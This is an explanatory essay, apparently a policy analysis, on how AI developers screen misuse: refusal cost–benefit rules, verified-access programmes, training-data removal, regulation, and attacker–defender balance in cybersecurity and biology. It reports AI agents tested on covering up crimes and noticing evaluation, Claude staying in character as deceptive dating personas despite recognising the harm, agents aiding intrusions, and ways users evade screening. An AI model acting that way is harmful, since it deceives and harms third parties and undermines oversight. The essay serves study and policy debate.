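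One scenario with such forceful instructions is weak evidence of how often agents would cover up real crimes. The perfect scores at the bottom of the table are also hard to interpret. Rivasseau based the scenario on a published Anthropic experiment, so the models that refused may have learned from similar examples. They may also have recognised that it was a test. When he repeated the runs with a question about this, Claude Sonnet 4 answered every time that it was being evaluated, and GPT-5.2 did so in 7 of 10 runs, though the question itself may have prompted those answers. Developers have released many newer models since then.

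### What a wrongful refusal costs

Stricter screening catches more misuse and also turns away more people who mean no harm. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 analysis by an AI security company, argues that any refusal policy will make both kinds of mistake, so a developer should weigh them against each other openly. In cybersecurity, a wrongful refusal can make people less safe by delaying a defender's work.

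The comparison can be written as a simple rule. Refusing does more good than harm when

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the user is malicious, *H* is the harm a malicious user would cause with the help, *s* is the share of that harm a refusal would prevent, and *C* is the cost of refusing a harmless user. In the earlier illustration, about 1 in 110 people who asked for a specific harmful thing were malicious, compared with 1 in 67,000 who asked for a general capability. If a wrongful refusal costs $20 in lost time and a refusal always prevents the harm, refusing is worthwhile when the harm would exceed about $2,200 for the specific request and about $1.3 million for the general one. If half of the malicious users could get the same help elsewhere, both figures would double.

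This rule explains why a developer might knowingly block thousands of harmless people. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it updated the classifier, which reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. By the company's later standard, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The updated classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional drug researchers can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

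Switching to a weaker model reduces *C*, because the harmless user still gets an answer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the launch, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that users' practical alternative was to have the weaker model all the time. He wants far fewer false alarms, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious, but he understands why Anthropic's priority is to avoid missing misuse.

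The rule also implies that screening will become stricter as models improve, because *H* rises with what the model can do. For example, according to Anthropic's September system card, Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity than earlier models, so the company chose a wider safety margin, knowing this would block some benign work.

Irregular's main advice is to do more than allow or refuse. A developer can also allow a request and monitor what follows, allow it after verifying the user, or refuse it and keep watching. To choose between these responses, Irregular suggests four kinds of evidence:

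- How harmful the request looks. Encrypting large parts of a file system in a non-standard way, for instance, usually suggests ransomware.
- How much expertise it involves.
- The user's history.
- Its timing. A program that exploits a newly announced flaw is more dangerous than one for a flaw that most people have already repaired.

Irregular recommends verifying users who ask for expert techniques and being more relaxed about basic ones that anyone can look up. This works better for information than for agents, because a novice who finds a basic technique in a textbook may be unable to use it, while an agent can carry it out for them. User history can also be misleading. Anthropic found that one politically motivated hacker had used stolen access keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

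### Named dangers and general help

In Anthropic's 2026 cases, as in the oversight of biology and DNA orders, screening worked best when a request contained something the screen's designers had listed in advance.

| What the user wanted | What the screening did |
|---|---|
| A grant application for making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A classifier blocked it |
| Help with research on adapting bird flu to mammals | Classifiers limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
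| A grant application about immune-evasion genes in relatives of smallpox, with the aim of weakening a virus | Nothing blocked it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| Computer designs for toxins, mostly described as medical research | The classifier let most of it through, as its designers intended |
| Supplier searches, price requests and tender documents for a Russian buyer | The requests looked "individually mundane", and Anthropic banned the account later |

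Anthropic does not claim that any of these biologists meant harm, so the two successes at the top of the table show that a classifier can recognise a dangerous kind of experiment, but not whether it can identify a person who intends harm. The company concludes that in highly technical dual-use work, where no classifier can reliably identify intent, a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm.

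General help is harder to screen because the harm often lies outside the conversation. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app. The deception was in the advertising, which promised that everyone on the apps was human, and in the charges for continuing to chat. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

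By the time a developer discovers what a user wanted general help for, the user may no longer need it. A consultant in Mali used Claude as the main engineer for a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on the client's own computers with a different model, so the ban did not affect it. Late detection is a particular problem for an assistant whose training rewards giving people lasting abilities.

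### Do long tasks hide a purpose or reveal it?

Agents are likely to make screening harder. Someone using a chatbot to plan a break-in has to ask dozens of questions, any of which might reveal the plan. With an agent, the same person can give one broad instruction and let the agent work out the rest. Anthropic found criminals giving Claude a stolen password and a general goal, then leaving it to explore the network, write programs and repeat the process until it had the data. If several agents share the work, each may have too little context to recognise the crime.

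Agents also leave less time to react. In one of these thefts, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation can help later victims but not that company.

On the other hand, a broad instruction has to include a goal. "Break into this company" is easier to refuse than forty technical questions, so the user has to lie about the goal or go back to dividing up the work. An agent also sees more than a chatbot does, because an agent that searches a database can read the names in it, while a chatbot that only explains how to search it doesn't learn whose database it is. In the espionage campaign, Claude recorded the stolen passwords in its notes. It also sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence, which an honest security test would rarely require.

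Several of the other cases also became much clearer as the work went on:

- The Russian buyer's price requests looked ordinary, but he also had Claude write briefings for his director that described the purchases as a way round European trade controls.
- A group in Yemen hid what its guidance software was for. It then test-fired a rocket, and within hours it was asking Claude why the test had failed.
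- A Chinese researcher building a simulation of radar jamming changed its default scenario, partway through the project, to 12 targets in Taiwan.

On this evidence, the purpose of a long task tends to be clear from the whole record but hard to see when a screen judges one request at a time. Agents could therefore make misuse easier to catch, if a monitor follows each project from start to finish and can interrupt it within minutes. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing ways to detect this kind of multistep activity.

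Even that monitor would cover only one company's traffic. The chikungunya application came through a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The service's developers had another company's model answer questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

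## Can deciding who gets access make up for weak screening?

Even when the purpose of a request is unclear, an operator can consider who is asking and how much damage the capability could do. Under *verified access*, users get stronger capabilities only after someone has checked their identity or purpose. A developer can also withhold a capability from nearly everyone for a time, or never train the model to have it.

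### Credentials instead of explanations

A user can invent a reason for a request in seconds, but faking a biosafety certificate takes more work. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a system based on this difference. His example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape immunity and has split that plan into innocent-looking questions. The system would have four steps:

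1. Experts divide a sensitive field into categories of content and rate the risk of each.
2. The developer chooses a check for each category. In biology, basic knowledge might need none, gene-editing protocols an identity check, and viral surface proteins a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, a classifier decides which category the answer belongs to.
4. If the user lacks the right credential, the system refuses and explains which check would unlock the answer. When the classifier is unsure, the system can answer and keep a fuller log.

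Checking who users are can help even when their requests don't reveal their intent, but how much it helps depends on how much harder the check is for malicious users to pass. Suppose 90% of the harmless people who want a general capability can pass, but only 9% of the malicious ones. The share of people asking for the capability who mean harm would then fall from 1 in 67,000, as in the earlier illustration, to 1 in 670,000 among those who pass. If a wrongful refusal costs $20, refusing someone who passed would be worthwhile only if a malicious user would do more than about $13 million in harm, up from $1.3 million without the check.

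Wybitul argues that checks are a clear improvement when developers offer them only for requests they would otherwise refuse, since users who decline the check lose nothing. Requiring credentials for help that is now freely available has a downside, but he thinks it would be small in biology. He estimates that even requiring a check for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Identity checks cost less than $2 per user.

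The 0.85% is low because few people ask about pathogens. In the usage data behind the estimate, more than a third of Claude's conversations in early 2025 fell under computing and mathematics, so a check on general programming help would affect far more people. Wybitul's categories also do not solve the master-key problem, since he acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that people need for harmless work.

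### Who gets in, and on what terms

Anthropic and OpenAI both ran verified access programmes in 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
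| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their business registration. All applicants describe their security work. For the middle tier, a testing firm must also show evidence of expertise, such as a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm without such evidence needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the top tier.

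Members accept that Anthropic keeps their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in either of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

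A member firm needs separate approval to do security work for clients. Usually, the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed and never uses the model directly. Much like the end-user check in export controls, this is meant to stop a verified firm from acting as a front for unverified customers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of what each level of access allowed in May 2026. A user first asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw. The ordinary model refuses or offers defensive tools instead, while the same model with trusted access writes the demonstration. The user then asks to run the attack on a live website. Trusted access is not enough for that, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the version for specialised work, writes a program to do it and tries it on a test system. OpenAI trained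 this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5.

The second request doesn't show that the site's owner has agreed. The operator has to rely on what it knows about the account, but a respectable tester can still attack the wrong machine. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission. OpenAI also requires stronger login security from people using its most permissive models, because a criminal who steals a verified account gets its privileges.

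In biology, the checks focus more on institutions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model for organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff. The model was available only in the United States from April until September, when it opened to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service after a review that includes their biosafety and security controls.

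Anthropic moved more slowly. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, it kept biologists and chemists on its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government. It has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which extends to the more capable Mythos models and relaxes some of their biology safeguards.

These programmes show that verification is practical, but the companies' descriptions omit the figures needed to judge how well it works, such as how many malicious applicants were turned away or how often verified users later caused harm. The programmes also mostly unlock specific kinds of task. Users don't need to pass a check before an ordinary model will write software, teach them a new field or run a long project.

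### Leaving the dangerous material out

Checking users doesn't help once anyone can download the model. The Chinese company Moonshot therefore removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make it less useful for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot then measured how often several models could exploit real software flaws.

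| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Moonshot kept those skills, and the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Moonshot may also have missed some of the relevant material, and the scores don't show which reason matters more. DeepSeek's open model does better on this test, and an attacker could download that instead.

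Research on *distillation*, training one model on a stronger model's answers, also suggests that dangerous skills come partly from general ones. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the answers it was trained on contained little about either subject. Removing data should work better for specialised knowledge that few other tasks need, such as how to grow a particular pathogen. Trying to remove knowledge after training is less dependable because, according to research that Wybitul cites, many methods only hide it.

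A developer can also limit who gets to use a finished model. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* describes a period in 2026 when only approved American organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5. By October, the Cyber Verification Program allowed verified individuals with ordinary paid subscriptions to use later Mythos models. A limited release lets a developer watch a small group of known users before admitting more people, but everyone else has to wait for the benefits.

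### The conditions that made buyer controls work

| What helped controls on buyers | A model on the developer's computers | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes for the most capable models, but resellers add more | No, because anyone with a copy can supply it |
| A point where someone can stop delivery | Yes, at every answer | Only before release |
| Repeated contact | Yes, if the developer keeps records and can link accounts | No |
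| Power to inspect | Covers use of the model, but not what the user does elsewhere | None |
| Serious penalties for lying | Mainly loss of access, unless a court or regulator acts | Almost none |

An AI company has one advantage over a seller of machine tools. The seller has to decide whether to supply a buyer before the goods leave. The AI company helps one answer at a time, so it can stop partway through a project, though the user keeps whatever they have already learned.

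The weakest point of access control is that intermediaries can hide the real customer, as when a Dutch trader supplied Iraq with mustard gas ingredients. Anthropic reports that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba copied Claude's answers through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, then quickly moved to a second set when Anthropic banned the first. Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts and passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them.

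Verification makes each new account more expensive to create, and rules against resale help where a company can enforce them.

### What six months can buy

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If this gap lasts, anyone will be able to download a model with a given cybersecurity capability about half a year after companies release that capability only to verified users.

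How much the delay helps depends on how long defenders need to prepare. If software companies need four months to repair the flaws a new model can find, and start when the closed model comes out, they will finish before an equally capable open model appears. If hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable equipment, they will still be exposed for about 18 months. In biology, a new vaccine or better screening of DNA orders could take longer still. The delay also gives developers time to study attempted misuse and governments time to act, but only if criminals cannot easily get round the controls on the closed model.

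The six-month gap is not guaranteed, because it depends on competition and distillation can shorten it. The estimate is also for cybersecurity, so it may not hold in other fields. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American government test of the older Kimi K3. The model was well behind the leading American models at attacking software, but it did not refuse to help with such work. The next version of Kimi scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's own hacking test, even with the cuts.

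Refusals offer little protection once a model is public, because a user can train them away. Users can also train the model to empower people, using Ellis and colleagues' published method, so access controls at a few large companies would not prevent someone from building a goal-indifferent assistant. Those controls can keep people from building one with the strongest models for a while.

### What the rules ask of developers

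The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is voluntary draft guidance. In it, the institute asks developers to identify, measure and plan for the ways people might misuse a model, protect the model from theft, reduce the risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose what they have done. NIST, which includes the institute, issued this second draft in January 2025, days before a new administration revoked one of the executive orders it was based on.

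The draft covers models that work in many contexts and could perform dangerous tasks well. It lists this breadth as the first difficulty in managing misuse, because developers cannot anticipate every use. But its detailed advice is about chemical, biological and cyber threats. It tells developers to consider the *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do. For an assistant trained to widen users' options, someone would still have to decide which of the added options were dangerous.

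The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose a *systemic risk*. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights. They began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

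Unlike the biology rules, this law partly covers broad help, because a model can come under review for being large and general, even if nobody has raised a concern about pathogens. However, the Commission's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, focuses on specific dangers. It requires them to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They must also look for other systemic risks, which could include mass surveillance built from ordinary programming help. Neither the law nor the American draft requires developers to measure how much an assistant increases a malicious user's abilities in general.

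### The case against gatekeepers

Verified access reduces users' privacy. A company that holds a user's passport details and a record of their questions can leak both or hand them to a government. Wybitul recommends auditing tools that summarise usage without revealing individual conversations. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on cloud systems they control, but this doesn't help individuals. A company can limit the loss of privacy by checking only users who need dangerous capabilities, but the system then depends, again, on the company identifying which capabilities are dangerous.

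Some honest people cannot pass access checks. In the earlier example, a check that 90% of harmless users can pass would exclude about 100,000 harmless people in a million to stop nine malicious ones. A skilled tester who works alone cannot join Anthropic's upper tiers. Researchers in poorer countries may be unable to get the certificates that Wybitul's system would accept. He suggests that developers approve such people individually until better arrangements exist.

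Companies have tried to widen access in other ways. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers sponsored access to trusted developers of biological defences. This funding helps people who qualify but can't pay, but not people who have the skill and lack the paperwork. Wybitul's argument that checking users is better than refusing them is more persuasive, as long as developers would otherwise have refused. But once a verification programme exists, a company may find it easier to block more requests from people who aren't verified.

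Gatekeepers also gain power over their customers. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and a rejected applicant's main remedy is to apply again after seven days. Governments can also override the company. The export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted for weeks, according to ERP Today. Turner, in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*, describes the company preparing to restore worldwide access after the United States lifted the ban. A foreign hospital could have met every condition and still lost the service. Published criteria and independent appeals would limit this power. Competition between suppliers would give rejected applicants an alternative, but it would also help malicious ones unless suppliers shared their reasons for refusing them.

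Insiders are the hardest people to stop. The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at a US Army laboratory, had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before a trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the question. A scientist with his record would have passed almost any credential check.

Users may also be honest about their own purpose but wrong about their employer's. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce these risks somewhat. A company also has to keep monitoring people after approving them, and it will more easily detect someone whose work suddenly changes than someone whose normal job involves dangerous work.

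### After the harm

*Liability* would shift some of the cost of a missed case from the victims to the AI company, and the prospect of paying can make companies more careful. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and do not require victims to prove that its maker was at fault. Under these rules, a criminal's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage.

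Victims still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect contributed to the harm. That may be possible if an agent attacked a hospital after its safeguards failed. It would be much harder if an assistant had spent six months making someone a better programmer without malfunctioning. Liability also has little effect on harms larger than a company could pay for, or on an open-weight developer that has no assets where the victims live.

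*Incident reporting* requires companies to tell an authority about serious harm, and it can reveal patterns that no single company would notice. Under the EU's code of practice, developers have between 2 and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the kind of harm. Verified identities and stored records make such reports more useful, because investigators can trace who received the help. But companies report only after a specific event, such as the theft of a database. A user's gradual improvement usually triggers no report until after a crime, and by then the assistant's logs may be gone.

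## Does giving everyone more capability help defenders as much as attackers?

Every check on users or requests burdens honest people in some way, and checks are least effective for general help. A developer could instead screen very little, give everyone the same capable assistant, and rely on honest users to protect themselves and one another. Whether this is reckless depends on how much the assistant also helps defenders.

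### The case for screening less

In the earlier illustration, 10 users in a million are malicious. The other 999,990 include the administrators, programmers and doctors who would have to stop them, so a rule that slows down the attackers may slow down far more defenders.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, favour *resilience*, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. In the May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they give the example of *fuzzers*, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers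 do.

Kapoor and Narayanan also consider it brittle to rely on restricting access to a capability. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

Openness suits software for another reason. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that software flaws are hard to keep secret and that knowledge of them prompts programmers to fix them. An army, by contrast, gains little from publishing a map of its land mines.

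Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more concerned about concentrated power. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he calls for faster progress on technologies that protect people. He also prefers technologies that spread power rather than let a small elite decide what is right for everyone. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him objecting to plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". A company that decides who may use its best models is an example of such a group.

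None of these writers wants to remove every limit. According to Coinlive, Buterin supports legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a way to slow AI hardware worldwide in an emergency. He also favours defensive technology over offensive technology, and an assistant that is indifferent to its users' goals doesn't make that distinction. His arguments and those of the Princeton researchers therefore support wide access better than they support indifference to users' goals.

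### When ten people outweigh a million

The number of harmless users matters less when one successful misuse can do enormous damage. Suppose the assistant is worth $100 to each harmless user, or about $100 million in all. The table compares that gain with two hypothetical kinds of misuse.

| | Theft | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| What the ten malicious users do | Each steals $1 million | There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them starts an epidemic costing $1 trillion |
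| Expected loss | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Expected loss if defences prevent 90% of the harm | $1 million | $100 million |

Wide access is clearly worthwhile in the theft example, but in the epidemic example the expected loss is ten times the gain, and even very good defences only make the two equal.

Better technology may not produce such defences. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that some capabilities may inherently favour attackers. For example, defenders with a model that is excellent at predicting how proteins behave might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model had helped someone design.

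Choosing between these two cases requires estimating how much harm one attack can do, what defence costs, how fast defences spread, and whether attackers and defenders benefit from the same capability.

### What happens when both sides improve?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If the software has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender independently finds *D*, then on average

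zero-days = *A* × (1 − *D* / *N*)

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the result rises and then falls:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few of the flaws in a piece of software, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected better automated tools to help attackers first and defenders later, if defenders could find flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

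They identify four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can stop attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point.
- With less investment, some gaps remain for the attacker to use.
- The attacker succeeds overall only by succeeding somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point, because interceptors interfere with one another. If each incoming missile meets one interceptor that works 90% of the time, an average of 1 missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 10 get through in an attack of 100. Doubling both the missiles and the interceptors therefore doubles the damage.

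Even for software, defenders get the favourable results in the table only if they keep up with attackers. If an attacker finds 90 flaws and a school finds 10, the attacker has 81 zero-days. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects to relying on Garfinkel and Dafoe's result because it assumes that organisations will invest in defence. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

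The model also treats a flaw as harmless once a defender finds it. To allow for slow repairs, suppose defenders fix only a share *f* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The attacker then has *A* × (1 − *f* × *D* / *N*) usable flaws. If *f* is below one half, there is no turning point, and equal improvements in finding flaws keep helping the attacker until both sides have found every flaw. If defenders fixed only 12% in time, the attacker would still have 88 usable flaws after both sides had found all 100.

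### Cybersecurity in 2026

AI has sharply increased the number of security flaws that people find. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), a French news report, cites the security company VulnCheck's count of more than 100,000 new flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with AI's help.

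Even if attackers exploit the same share of flaws as before, a larger total means more exploited flaws. At a share of 1.4%, for example, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, while a total below 50,000 would include fewer than 700. Actual counts of exploited flaws have risen less than the total number of flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds.

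These counts don't measure damage. An exploited flaw counts once whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000. A doubling of recorded flaws also doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous, since many of the flaws already existed and people can now fix them.

The exploited share for 2026 will also change as attackers exploit older flaws. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation. That figure is probably too high for recent flaws, because the government list he used began only in late 2021 and recorded many earlier attacks late.

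So far, AI seems to have helped people find flaws more than it has helped them carry out attacks. The security company Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). But defenders' discoveries can also help attackers. Greig describes a serious flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust's software. One group was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more were doing so by the end of the week. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study published fixes and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them yet.

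### Found, reported, fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to the company's strongest models to find and repair security flaws. By 2 November, the project's public ledger of flaws in open-source software listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to *maintainers*, the programmers who look after the software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the full breakdown.

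The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German analysis, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, about 12% of the 5,087 Anthropic had reported. Neither the 217 nor the 629 includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft make privately to their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes another large group of repairs that the ledger leaves out.

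The 4,866, however, is probably too high as a count of real dangers. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. Curl may not be typical, but its maintainers still had to spend time on all 34.

Both sets of figures point to a bottleneck after discovery. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that the ledger gained 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has a reason to be critical, but Anthropic also says that human checking limits its progress. The 12% repair rate is far below the 50% at which the adjusted model starts to favour defenders, though many of the reports are recent and more repairs will follow.

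Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that defenders benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws, because the defender can then remove what the attacker would have used. If the repair is slow, however, the attacker can find the flaw while it is still open. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AI is making it more likely that others will find the same flaw. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. Shorter deadlines put pressure on maintainers to act, but they also give attackers the details of any flaw that is still unrepaired when the deadline passes.

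Even after a maintainer writes a fix, every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Moody's found that this took a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Rapid7 looked at serious flaws that were newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026, and found that attackers began exploiting them an average of three days after disclosure. The two studies cover different flaws, and Moody's used data from February, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many organisations are exposed for weeks.

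Defenders gained from AI in 2026, mostly in finding software flaws. If more people had the same tools, they would find more flaws, but that would do little for a hospital that has nobody to install the fixes.

### Why biology is different

| | Cybersecurity | Infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one success | Often limited to a few organisations, though flaws in common software can affect thousands | Can keep spreading without any further effort by the attacker |
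| Cost of defence | A fix is cheap to copy but takes staff time to install | Vaccines need trials, factories, stockpiles and people willing to take them |
| Speed of defence | Weeks to months | Months to years |
| Value of the same capability to each side | Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it | Knowing how to make a pathogen does not provide a treatment |

The first Covid vaccine arrived exceptionally fast. British regulators approved it about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. By then, countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths, and most people in the world still had to wait many more months for a dose.

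Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why extra investment might not eventually favour the defender. A programmer who finds a flaw in a program can remove it, but identifying a pathogen does not make anyone immune to it. Defenders also can't stockpile a vaccine for every pathogen someone might create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

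Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack takes much more than information. An attacker also has to get materials and specialised equipment, and needs practical skills that people mostly learn by doing. Governments could therefore screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps, without restricting AI.

This is a strong argument for controls on laboratories and suppliers, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. But it moves the screening elsewhere without removing the need for it. The controls also have serious gaps, as the test orders for 1918 influenza DNA showed. And an assistant that spends months troubleshooting a user's experiments provides some of the practical skill that attackers are supposed to lack.

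Defences that work against many pathogens at once would strengthen the case for wide access. Buterin counts growing interest in indoor air quality as part of the past year's progress, and cleaner air would reduce the spread of airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. But installing air-cleaning equipment in enough buildings would take years, while a new model can reach its users in a day.

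### Where indifference looks tolerable

Helping users whatever their goals seems tolerable for most everyday work, such as writing, scheduling, study and moving objects around a home. Some users will cheat or steal with this help, but one person can usually do only limited harm, and victims can turn to the police and the courts. Screening all of this work would also give a few companies extraordinary power over what people can do, and Buterin's objection is most persuasive here.

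The balance between attackers and defenders is closer in programming. Help with writing software, or with finding and fixing flaws in one's own systems, probably benefits defenders at least as much as attackers. Working attacks on other people's systems benefit attackers more, as long as many targets take three months to install a fix. Limiting those attacks to verified users for a time is reasonable, provided defenders use the delay to make repairs. Public money for software maintainers and hospital security staff would probably achieve more than finding more flaws.

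Helping users whatever their goals is hardest to defend when they want practical help with pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Most users are honest, but that isn't enough to justify giving everyone this help, because the possible harm is too great and the defences are too slow. Refusing it to unverified users affects few people and gives whoever controls access little power over anyone else's life.

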